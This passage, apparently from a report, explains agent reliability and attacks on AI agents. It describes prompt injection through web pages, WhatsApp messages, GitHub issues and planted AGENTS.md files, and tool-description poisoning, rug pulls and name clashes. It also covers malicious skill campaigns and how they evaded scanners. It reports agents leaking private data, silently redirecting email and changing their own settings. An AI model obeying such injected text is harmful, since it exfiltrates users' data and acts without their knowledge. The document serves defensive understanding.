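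Differences between jobs have the opposite effect. If an agent's errors cluster in a few types of job, it completes more of the others than the formula predicts. As a rough test using OpenAI's figures, suppose agents made errors at a constant rate per hour of work. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate. Given a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, we would expect about 21% on tasks of four to eight hours, but OpenAI reports 35%. In March it reported 13%, when we would have expected 5%. Long tasks therefore fail less often than the formula predicts, perhaps because researchers choose the long tasks that agents do well.

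The formula still helps explain claims about how long a task an agent can manage, which often refer to a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of software tasks agents complete at that rate, measured by the time a human professional would need, had doubled about every seven months for six years. With a constant rate of errors, an agent that completes half of its eight-hour tasks would complete 80% of tasks lasting two and a half hours, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. Going from seven minutes to eight hours takes about six doublings, or three and a half years at that pace. The real gap may be different, since agents do better on long tasks than a constant error rate implies, but a user who wants an assistant to pay bills unsupervised needs a success rate much closer to 99% than to 50%.

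### Getting the same thing right every time

Most people give a personal agent some of the same jobs repeatedly. If a model orders the weekly shopping correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only about a one-in-five chance of getting through a year without a mistake (0.97⁵² is about 0.21). Ordinary benchmarks can miss this problem because they often report how many tasks a model gets right on a single attempt or on the best of several.

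*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency directly, using 544 questions that a Google team wrote and most people find easy. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count the ones at the front with no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions, so that a model can't do well by getting only one wording right.

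The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When one success in several tries was enough, they scored 100%. But when they had to be right on every try and every related version of a question, their average fell to 85.8%, and the lowest score among them was 80.5%. These models could evidently answer the questions, but not reliably. Among all 18 models, the gap between the most lenient and the strictest measure ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

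The team chose questions that models were likely to get wrong. It kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four tries, so models probably do better on easy questions in general. But the exam tests only single answers without tools, because the team wanted to measure the models and not the software around them. An agent can also fail for other reasons, such as a website being down or a search result being out of date.

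Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. This is a reason to connect an agent to a text API when one exists, instead of having it read prices from a screenshot. It also suggests that some users will see more errors than others. An agent that often misreads one brand's packaging could get the order wrong almost every week for a family that buys that brand, while a family that doesn't buy it could be unaffected.

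### When an agent has too many tools

Each tool also adds an option for the model to choose from and a description that takes up space in its context window. The description of Station Bikes' "find_bikes" tool takes roughly 150 tokens. With 400 tools whose descriptions were that long, every prompt would contain about 60,000 tokens of descriptions before any of the user's material.

The cost is easier to fix. Franzen gives Claude Fable 5.2's price as $8 per million input tokens, or $10 per million to store text in the cache and $0.20 per million to read it back. The table shows what the tool descriptions alone would cost over a 50-step job. In the last row, the agent starts with only a search tool, finds the five tools it needs and keeps all six descriptions in the prompt.

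| Method | Description tokens per step | Cost over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 descriptions, no caching | 60,000 | $24.00 |
| All 400 descriptions, cached | 60,000 | $1.19 |
| Search tool and five others, no caching | 900 | $0.36 |

Caching removes about 95% of the cost, but the model still has to choose among 400 tools. Searching for tools on demand reduces the number of descriptions by almost 99% but adds a step or two.

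Similar tools are easy to confuse. A Dot connected to Slack, Microsoft Teams and two email accounts has at least four ways to send a message, and the instruction "let Priya know I'll be late" fits all of them. If the model picks the wrong one, the tool will probably still report success because it sent the message, but Priya may not see it until the next day. ChatGPT normally decides when to use a plugin, but a user can choose one by typing "@" and the app's name, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. This works well for a single request but helps less with an overnight job, because the user would have to know in advance which apps the agent will need.

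Searching for tools reduces confusion only if the search finds the right ones. If a job needs five tools and each search succeeds 95% of the time, the agent finds all five on its first attempts only 77% of the time. It can search again with different words if it detects that a tool is missing. A plausible but unsuitable result is worse, because in the 2023 Gorilla tests models given the wrong page of documentation could do worse than models given none. Current models are much better at ignoring irrelevant text, but they still can't use a tool that the search fails to find.

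Letting the model write code that calls the tools also helps, by reducing the number of separate decisions. If an agent looks up 20 hotels with 20 separate calls, each with a 99% chance of being right, it gets all 20 right 82% of the time. With a script, the model decides once how to look up a hotel, and the computer repeats it exactly. But a mistake in the script is repeated too. If it reads a price per room as a price per person, all 20 prices will be wrong in the same way and will look consistent with one another. Anthropic measured the benefits of this method on web research with basic search tools, so its results don't show how much it would help an agent with hundreds of tools.

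The easiest remedy is to connect fewer tools. For the night in London, the agent needs a search engine, one spreadsheet and one email account. If the traveller switches off her second email account, Slack and the supermarket for that job, the agent can't choose them by mistake, and their descriptions no longer take up space in the context window.

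## How a connected tool can misdirect an agent

An agent can choose the right tool and still do harm. Suppose the traveller's agent has emailed three London hotels about a group rate, and one reply includes a request for AI assistants to send the guests' phone numbers, written in print too small for the traveller to notice. The email tool puts the whole message into the model's context window, and the model may then look up the numbers in her spreadsheet and send them.

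This is another case of prompt injection. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish it from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to break its safety rules. The agent in this example breaks no safety rule, since sending guests' details to a hotel is a normal part of booking. The problem is that the request came from a stranger. Natanzi and Tang call an injection indirect when it arrives in outside material such as an email, a web page or a tool's result. The attacker then only needs a way to put text where the agent will read it, not access to the agent itself.

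### Instructions and data in one stream of text

The model receives the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and the tool results so far as one sequence of tokens. Developers label the parts and train models to give a user's request more weight than a tool's result. This training creates only a tendency, and nothing in the code stops the model from following an instruction that appears in a tool's result.

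Databases once had a similar problem. Websites built database commands by pasting in what visitors typed, so a visitor could type part of a command and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. A language model receives its instructions and the text it works on through a single input, so programmers can't separate them in the same way.

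Training models to ignore every instruction in outside text wouldn't work either, because users often want an agent to follow some of them. The traveller may ask her agent to do whatever the hotel needs to confirm the booking, and a programmer may ask an agent to install a program by following its documentation. The model has to judge which instructions its user would want it to follow, and it sometimes judges wrongly.

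A warning in the prompt helps a little. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tested a rule against passing data between tool servers without the user's explicit confirmation. Against models from 2024, attacks that spread from one server to another succeeded 61.3% of the time without the rule and 47.2% with it.

### Hostile text in a result

In May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed how a web page could misdirect ChatGPT through its plug-ins. Willison (2023) called it the first working example he had seen of an injection that stole private data through them. Rehberger had ChatGPT open a web page with WebPilot, a plug-in for reading websites. Following instructions on the page, ChatGPT used the Zapier plug-in to fetch the latest email from a Gmail account, summarised it in 20 words, added the summary to a web address and opened that address with WebPilot.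 Opening an address sends it to the server that hosts the page, so a plug-in meant for reading websites could also send the summary to whoever ran the server.

An attacker can sometimes misdirect an agent by sending its user a message, without the user visiting a page. In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, connected the code editor Cursor to WhatsApp through an MCP server. An attacker who knew the user's phone number could send a WhatsApp message containing instructions. When the agent listed recent chats, the message entered its context window. The agent then changed the recipient of an outgoing message to the attacker's number and included the user's contacts in it.

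Invariant Labs found it slightly harder to put instructions in a tool's results than in its description, and had to rewrite the text to fit its surroundings. This may be because the model had learned in training to give less weight to results than to descriptions.

### Hostile text in a tool description

Tool descriptions enter the context window before the agent calls anything, so a hostile description can influence an agent that never calls the tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this attack "tool poisoning".

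Suppose the traveller also connects a weather server, and the description of its forecast tool includes a false rule about sending email. The model uses the descriptions as a manual for all its tools. A good manual may explain how one tool works with another, so the email rule doesn't necessarily look wrong.

In a test, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a trusted email server and a hostile server whose only tool added two numbers. The adding tool's description contained a false rule about the email tool. The agent then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient, and didn't mention the change to the user. In another test, when the user asked for a sum, the agent read the user's private login keys and passed them to the adding tool as an extra input.

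Cursor asked the user to approve these calls, but its dialog showed only part of the input and left out the keys. In the WhatsApp test, the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number as the recipient and "Hi" as the message, with the stolen text hidden further to the right.

Running the hostile server in a sandbox wouldn't have prevented the redirected emails, because the server only had to supply a description. The agent then redirected the emails using the trusted email tool.

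### Tools that change after approval

Reading a tool's description before approving it helps only if the description stays the same. In another version of the WhatsApp test, Invariant Labs ran a server with a tool that returned an interesting fact each day, and the user approved it. The second time the server started, it supplied a new description with a false rule about WhatsApp messages, and the agent sent the user's chat history to the attacker. The attack did not require the agent to call the fact tool. WhatsApp's encryption did not prevent this, because the agent was reading the messages on the user's behalf.

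A server can change a tool's description after the user installs it, which security researchers call a "rug pull". Clients at the time might show the description during installation, but they didn't report later changes. The NSA wrote in May 2026 that a trusted server could often change its functions or its access to data without anyone's approval, and that users often didn't know. A background update can therefore give an approved service access to sensitive material without triggering a review.

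Most changes are harmless. Station Bikes may add a booking tool or correct a misleading sentence. If a client asked for approval each time, its users would get used to clicking "yes". A client can detect a changed description by comparing it with the old one, but it can't detect a change in a remote server's code.

Invariant Labs points out that a server could also supply the hostile description only for a short time or only to certain users. A reviewer who connects on another day would see an ordinary tool.

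### Two tools with the same name

An attacker can also exploit a name clash, where two servers both offer a tool called "find_bikes". The harness might refuse to start, rename one of the tools or keep only one. If it keeps the attacker's, the model chooses "find_bikes" for good reasons and sends the traveller's dates to the wrong company, possibly without having followed any hostile instruction.

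The NSA describes agent programs that looked up tools by name in public registries or among local files. Attackers could use a matching name to make such a program load their code. MCP clients often had no way to specify exactly which of two tools to use.

Refusing tools with duplicate names is a simple defence. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested 45 attacks, 14 of which reused a legitimate tool's name. Pydantic AI, a popular kit for building agents, rejected all 14 before the model received anything. Its developers hadn't designed the rule against duplicate names as a defence against hostile descriptions, and an attacker can get around it by choosing a new name.

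### The confused deputy

The traveller's agent can read her spreadsheet, so a stranger who can't may try to get the agent to read it for them. Computer scientists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that has authority to act for one person and is tricked into using that authority by someone who lacks it.

*ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, applies this idea to the 2023 demonstration and calls the attack "cross plugin request forgery". The name comes from an older attack on web browsers, in which a hostile page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user is signed in. The hostile page usually can't read the reply, so the main danger is that the request changes something, such as a password. *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, from the same blog, explains that with an agent, requests that only read data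 are dangerous too, because ChatGPT had several ways to pass on what a plug-in returned.

In 2023, Rehberger counted 445 approved plug-ins, 51 of which used OAuth and so probably acted through their users' accounts, according to Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*. He tried a few and could attack several, but the sample was too small to show what share of the 51 were vulnerable. One that he could attack, Chat with Code, worked with users' GitHub repositories (code projects). In his demonstration, a web page could get ChatGPT to steal private code and make all of a user's private repositories public. OpenAI removed the plug-in from its store.

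A similar attack worked two years later with GitHub's own MCP server. Anyone can post an issue, usually a bug report, on a public GitHub repository. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a fictional user asked Claude Desktop to look at the issues on a public repository, and one issue contained instructions for the agent. The agent, running Claude Opus 4, followed them. It read the user's private repositories and published what it found in a proposed change to the public one. The leaked details included private project names, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

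Every tool in this demonstration was genuine. GitHub received valid requests from an agent the user had authorised, so it had no obvious reason to refuse them. Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users had chosen "Always Allow". Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by changing its server.

GitHub could still reduce the damage. It announced in August 2025 that its server would inspect tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This check would probably have missed most of what leaked in the demonstration, because a sentence about a person's salary lacks the recognisable format that tokens often have. Limiting the agent to the public repository would have worked better, since that would have left it nothing private to publish. The NSA criticises the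 server because users instead gave it broad access to both their public and private repositories.

### Why harmless tools can be dangerous together

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. The traveller's hotel agent has all three, because it reads her colleagues' details in the spreadsheet, reads web pages and hotels' replies, and sends email. The table shows what happens if she removes just one of them.

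| What she removes | How | What the attacker loses | What the attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | She gives the agent only the number of rooms and the budget, and a new email account for this job | The colleagues' names and phone numbers | Get the agent to send false or embarrassing emails, or negotiate with the wrong hotel |
| Outside content | She chooses the hotels, and the agent writes to them but doesn't read web pages or replies | The usual way to deliver instructions | Use a hostile tool description, or text in a spreadsheet that other people can edit |
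| Sending | The agent writes drafts, she sends them herself, and it can't open web addresses that it has composed | The way to get the data out | Get the agent to change the spreadsheet or recommend an overpriced hotel |

She needs a new email account in the first case because her own would give the agent all three abilities: it contains private messages, anyone can write to it, and the agent can send mail from it. GitHub's server also provided all three in Invariant's test. The number of connected applications is therefore a poor measure of the danger, since one broad integration can be worse than five narrow ones.

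Each removal also makes the agent less useful. If it can't read the hotels' replies, it can't compare their group rates. Maloyan and Namiot tested a strict version of this approach, in which no information could pass from one server to another. The success rate of attacks across servers fell from 61.3% to 8.7%, but the share of normal tasks that agents completed also fell, from 94.2% to 61.8%. Asking the user before information passed between servers kept task completion at 87.4% and reduced the success rate of attacks to 31.7%, though this assumes that users read the requests carefully.

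### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

It can be hard to tell what counts as outside content. Many coding agents look in their working folder for a file called AGENTS.md, where developers write instructions for them. Following this file is part of the agent's job, just as following a skill is.

*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, October 2026) reports that the company Forever Security found a hostile AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but directed OpenAI's coding agent Codex to install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the installation. Unlike the demonstrations with WhatsApp and GitHub, this was a real attempted attack.

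Nobody knows how the attacker got the file into the customer's Downloads folder. Forever's researchers showed in a test that a website could have put it there, because a browser can save a file to that folder without the user's approval. Operating systems ask before they run a program from the internet, but they don't treat a text file as a program.

Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in folders it trusts, and it trusts the Downloads folder once the user has worked there. In Forever's tests, Codex changed its own settings and then ran the attacker's software in more than 90% of attempts. The settings applied to the whole computer, so later sessions in other projects also ran the attacker's command. The researchers ran the real package only once, in an isolated virtual machine, and mostly used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator.

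The researchers also wrote a file for Anthropic's Claude Code. The file presented a settings change as part of a company's internal network, but the change sent Claude Code's requests, with the user's login token, to a server the attacker controlled. This worked about 50% of the time. The researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool, but the two percentages don't measure how much harder, because they come from different attacks.

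Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents did what their designers intended. This seems too generous, since a coding agent could refuse to trust the Downloads folder, or ask before following an instruction file that has appeared since the last session. Neither change would protect against a hostile file in a project the user downloads deliberately. Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads, but it sells protection against such attacks, and its customers may not be typical.

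### How often attacks succeed

A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not how often it does. To measure that, two studies from 2026 ran large sets of attacks and counted the successes.

#### The same attacks with and without MCP

Maloyan and Namiot used 847 scenarios, adapting 710 from two existing collections of attacks on agents and writing 137 for MCP. They ran the tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, with tools connected through five MCP servers. For comparison, they connected equivalent tools as direct function calls, with the same attack text and similar delays.

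| Attack | Direct function calls | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a document or other resource | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Instructions in a tool's response | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Spread from one tool server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| All attacks | 26.4% | 52.8% |

Maloyan and Namiot conclude that MCP's design makes attacks more successful, mainly because it sets no boundaries between servers. But an agent that calls functions directly also puts all its results into one context window, and the same text in the same place should affect the model the same way however it arrived, so the lack of boundaries can't fully explain the difference. Some of it may come from how each version labelled and arranged the text. The study is better evidence that attacks worked well against 2024 models than that MCP caused half of the successes.

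It is also the source of a figure repeated in the trade press, a 78.3% success rate for attacks on agents with five connected servers. In that test, the attacker controlled one of the servers. The success rate was 47.8% with one server connected, 58.4% with two and 67.1% with three. The 78.3% figure measures how often an already hostile server succeeded against models that companies have since replaced, not how likely an agent with five ordinary servers is to be attacked.

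#### Eighteen models and 45 attacks

Shaikh and Montaruli, of the software company Dynatrace, tested newer models in July 2026. They combined 18 models with 45 attacks and 12 ways of building an agent, in 9,720 tests. Eleven of the 12 were frameworks, kits of ready-made code for building agents, and the twelfth used OpenAI's API without a framework.

Each agent received a harmless task, a legitimate server with five tools for files and web requests, and a hostile server. A shared folder contained a planted secret. The researchers also ran a web server that stood in for the attacker's and recorded every request it received. They counted an attack as successful if a request reached this web server, or if the agent made a tool call that targeted it or touched the planted secret.

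Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 tests that produced a result, or 22.9%. The evidence for these successes varies in strength:

- In 255 tests, the planted secret reached the attacker's web server.
- In 487, a request reached it without the secret.
- In 1,371, the agent made a hostile call, but no request arrived.

The proven thefts are therefore only 2.8% of the tests. However, most of the calls in the last group went to tools on the hostile server, which the researchers had built only to record calls. A real attacker would have kept whatever the agent sent. Another 290 of these calls only read the planted file. The 22.9% is best understood as how often agents acted on hostile instructions, and the share that would have lost data lies somewhere between 2.8% and 22.9%.

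The choice of framework usually made little difference. Nine of the 12 configurations had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. None of the 12 checked descriptions for hostile instructions. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because of its rule about duplicate names. AG2's was 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing call, even when the model issued one. The rate for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as program code, was 34.4%. These rates are averages, and the framework mattered more in some cases. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rate varied by 36.5 percentage points among the nine similar configurations.

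Differences between models were much larger. The table shows 10 of the 18.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Simple attacks often worked, such as descriptions containing plain instructions to read a file and send it somewhere. Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the theft as a compliance requirement succeeded 66.0% of the time, which suggests that safety training is weaker outside English. Instructions hidden in invisible characters failed in all 209 tests.

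Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of such problems to four organisations, which rejected all of them. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that hosts should review tool calls. LangChain, which makes the most downloaded framework in the study, said its library should pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft said an attacker would already have to control a server. It added that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted, though users can't safely assume this of a server they installed from a stranger.

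### What better training has and hasn't fixed

Attacks succeeded in 14.5% of tests against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in 1.9% against the next generation, Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 tests, citing the hostile description as the reason. Training can evidently teach a model to recognise many of these attacks.

Newer models aren't always safer. Mistral Large 3 did about twice as badly as Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli warn that models may become easier to attack as they get better at following instructions. Mistral's results fit that prediction but Anthropic's don't, so whether a newer model is safer probably depends on how much the company trains it to resist attacks.

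A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model resists attacks. The study didn't measure how well the models did their tasks when nobody was attacking them. A model that rarely manages to call a tool would look safe, and this may partly explain DeepSeek-R1's good result. The 45 attacks were based on published techniques, so some models may have seen similar ones in training. The attacks were also fixed, whereas a real attacker can rewrite the text until it works.

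Forever's tests three months later suggest that plausible text is still a problem. According to Markovic, the planted file worked partly because it was long and dull, whereas agents refused a short request to install the package. A model that has learned to notice urgent demands for passwords may still follow a malicious instruction on the fifth page of a style guide.

A model can recognise an attack and still carry it out. In four of the ten tests that Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it identified the text as a prompt injection but made the hostile call anyway.

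Even a very low attack success rate leaves a risk when many people use the same agent. If 0.4% of attacks succeed and an attacker sends one hostile email to each of 100,000 agents, about 400 agents will follow the email's instructions. For a user whose agent reads one such email, 0.4% is a large improvement on 14.5%, but the attacker may still consider 400 successes a good result because sending the emails costs almost nothing.

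The rates can also change without notice. Eight of the 18 model names in the study didn't specify a fixed version, so the provider could replace the model behind the name. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that no provider contractually guarantees resistance to prompt injection. A developer who chose a model for its score in July would have to rerun the tests after each update to know whether the score still applied.

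## What audits of tool marketplaces found

Tests with planted attacks show how agents react to hostile tools. To estimate how many such tools people publish, several research teams have audited the public marketplaces where users find new tools. Most of these audits looked at ClawHub, a marketplace of skills for an agent called OpenClaw. Their estimates of the share of malicious skills range from under 1% to about 17%, largely because the auditors counted different things at different times.

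### OpenClaw and its skills

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer, became popular in early 2026. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot, then briefly Moltbot, and settled on OpenClaw after a trademark request. The agent can run commands, change files and contact other computers, and many users connect it to their email, calendars and WhatsApp. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) warns that an attack on OpenClaw can affect the whole computer unless the agent runs in a sandbox.

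A skill for OpenClaw is a folder built around a text file called SKILL.md, which contains a short description and a set of instructions. If the description seems relevant to a task, the agent loads the whole file into its context window and follows the instructions. The folder may also contain scripts and reference material, but *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10% of ClawHub's skills included code files in May 2026.

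A skill without code can still be dangerous, because its instructions can tell the agent to download and run a program. The agent normally has the same rights on the computer as its user, so installing a skill is much like running a stranger's program. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called "math-calculator" that also gave an attacker remote control of the user's computer.

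According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), ClawHub required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill, and it didn't verify publishers' identities.

### One campaign with hundreds of skills

In late January 2026, the security company Koi began auditing all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) reports that 341 of them (11.9%) were malicious. An OpenClaw agent helped with the search, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding.

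Koi attributed 335 of the 341 to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills claimed to summarise YouTube videos, look up share prices or track cryptocurrency wallets. Another 29 had names such as "clawhubb", to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's own software.

The malicious tools had professional-looking documentation, with a "Prerequisites" section that included instructions to install another program first. On Windows, this program was a trojan in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners can't open. On a Mac, the user had to paste in a command that downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that copies saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent Atomic Stealer for $500 to $1,000 a month.

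The other six skills worked differently. Two could search a prediction market, but a hidden line of code let the attacker take control when someone ran a search. One claimed to be a weather tool but sent OpenClaw's stored credentials to an outside address. The last three asked users to install a fake sign-in program. Koi lists these three as a separate campaign, but their Mac version downloaded its malware from the same server ClawHavoc used, so the same people may have made them.

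VirusTotal, which checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, reported similar results on 2 February. It had analysed more than 3,000 skills and found hundreds with malicious characteristics, including 314 from one account. No antivirus engine flagged that account's "Yahoo Finance" skill, because the folder contained almost no code. Instead, its instructions told users to download the malware from another website. VirusTotal detected the problem by having a language model describe what those instructions would do.

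By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen to 7.7% because ClawHub had grown even faster. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* gives a higher total for the campaign, at least 1,184 skills by 5 February. Twelve accounts had published them, including one that published 677.

### Why the rates differ

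Other audits from the same period found far lower rates. *ClawdPwned*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, checked 2,556 ClawHub skills against OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications and found 49 likely to be malicious. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, scanned 3,984 skills for the security company Snyk and confirmed 76 as malicious. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkills*, confirmed 400 malicious skills among 150,108 from seven marketplaces.

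| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | How the auditors decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% | Search with an agent, all findings checked by a researcher |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% | Comparison with OWASP's list |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% | Automated scan, some results checked by hand |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% | Suspicious skills run in isolation, then checked by hand |
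| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | 400 | 0.27% | Automated scan, all flagged skills checked by hand |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% | ClawHub's own automated verdict |

Large campaigns account for much of the difference. Without the ClawHavoc campaign, Koi's count falls to 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or about 0.2%. The 11.9% figure describes the share of skills on ClawHub that were malicious that week, but 0.2% is a better guide to how often publishers outside the campaign uploaded malware. Liu and colleagues attribute 54.1% of their malicious skills to one group, and without it their rate would be about 0.07%. Of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills collected for *MalSkillBench* (2026), 86.3% used the fake prerequisite, so a scanner could score well on them by recognising only that trick.

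Another reason is that some published figures include careless skills as well as malicious ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found a critical security issue in 13.4% of skills and a security issue of some kind in 36.8%. The flagged skills include some that handle passwords carelessly or read web pages that a third party could fill with hostile text. Such a skill may be useful and have an honest author, but an attacker could exploit it.

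Even researchers mistake counts of skills with security issues for counts of malicious skills. Wang and colleagues cite Snyk as having documented 1,467 malicious payloads on ClawHub, but in the report by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 1,467 is the number of skills with a security issue, about 19 times the number they confirmed as malicious.

The word "malicious" also covers skills that may do what their users want but harm others. *ClawdPwned* counts a skill that manipulates Reddit votes as malicious, and ClawHub gave the same verdict to one that helps agents get past websites' defences against bots. A developer estimating how often skills attack the people who install them would need to exclude both.

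Beurer-Kellner and colleagues flagged suspicious downloads in 10.9% of ClawHub's skills, close to Koi's 11.9%. They didn't have time to review every flagged skill by hand, so the 76 they confirmed by hand is a minimum.

Liu and colleagues used a much stricter test. They searched two other marketplaces for suspicious patterns and found 4,287 candidates, then ran each one for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and keys. They saw suspicious behaviour in 762 cases and, after reading the code and logs, confirmed 157 as malicious. This test makes false accusations unlikely, but it misses skills that matched no pattern or waited longer than a minute to act. The marketplaces removed all 157.

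ClawHub deletes malicious skills when it learns of them, so the 206 from 31 May are those that remained after months of removals. The fall from 11.9% to 0.3% therefore doesn't show that attackers had stopped uploading malicious skills.

A user's estimated risk depends heavily on which rate is used. Someone who installed 20 skills at random would have a 92% chance of getting at least one malicious skill at Koi's rate, but only about 6% at a rate of 0.3%. In practice, users don't choose skills at random. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that the most popular tenth of ClawHub's listings received 47% of downloads by June, and ClawHavoc aimed many of its skills at cryptocurrency traders. Popularity isn't a reliable sign of safety, because the campaign's publishers inflated their download counts and ratings.

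### What automated scanning caught and missed

After the February reports, ClawHub began scanning the skills it published, and by the end of May it had three scanners. VirusTotal looks for known malware, a static analysis program searches code and text for risky patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines what a skill's instructions would let an agent do. In a final step called ClawScan, a language model reviews the results and information about the skill's origin, then labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

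It rated 37.8% of skills suspicious, meaning that someone should review them before trusting them. One was a remote control for Roku television devices, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It worked as described, but it could also receive commands through the messaging service Telegram, a feature its documentation didn't properly explain.

The scanners rarely flagged the same skills. Of all the skills, 52.8% were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 0.69% were flagged by all three. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawScan called malicious, whereas SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, argue that the scanners disagree because they examine different things. That is plausible, but measuring how often automated systems agree can't establish which of them is right.

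Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners with human judgement. Two reviewers studied 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results and decided which had a problem that deserved human review. A scanner based on a language model had flagged 61% of those skills, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. Among the skills that no scanner had flagged, an estimated 24% still deserved review. Many of these problems were probably not malicious, since the reviewers also flagged privacy and financial concerns. The sample came from only 276 skills, all unchanged since March, so the percentages may not hold for newer skills.

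#### Five skills that stayed available

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious skills that were still available between February and May 2026. It reported five:

- Two offered help with TradingView, a service for share-price charts, and used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc to install password-stealing software. ClawHub's scan had passed one and given no verdict on the other.
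- One began with a malicious command followed by 22 megabytes of padding, because many scanners skip very large files. Another company had exposed it in March, but users could still download it in mid-May.
- One gave financial advice and always recommended products through links that could earn its publisher a commission. It fetched the links from the publisher's website each time, so the publisher could change the recommendations after installation.
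- One had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency so that its operator could buy a new token cheaply before anyone else.

ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. These examples show that malicious skills got past the scanners, but not how often. The skills that gave financial advice and pooled cryptocurrency are hard for a malware scanner to recognise because they made money for their publishers through instructions rather than a malicious program. Unit 42 also cites a February estimate from Bitdefender, another security company, that about 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed were malicious. All these companies sell protection against such threats.

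#### Why a marketplace can't block everything suspicious

If ClawHub removed every skill that any scanner flags, it would lose more than half its listings. A more accurate scanner would help, but false alarms are hard to avoid because malicious skills are rare.

On a test with 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, Wang and colleagues' detector caught 92 of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged five of the others. About 95% of its warnings were therefore correct. Now suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 30 are malicious, and the detector makes errors at the same rates:

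- malicious skills flagged: 30 × 0.92 ≈ 28
- harmless skills flagged: 9,970 × 0.05 ≈ 499
- share of warnings that are correct: 28 ÷ 527 ≈ 5%

The detector did much better on real marketplaces than in the test, probably because most real skills were easier to judge. Of its 620 warnings, 400 (65%) were correct, though someone had to read all 620 to find out. Of the 400 confirmed skills, 262 came from three marketplaces that already claimed to check for security problems, including 230 from ClawHub.

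Other users provide little extra scrutiny. Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub's listings had no stars or comments in June, while 85% of the skills they could analyse contained signs of powerful capabilities, such as running commands or using the network. ClawHub had also stopped displaying the text of comments, so users who found a problem could no longer warn others there.

### Audits of MCP servers

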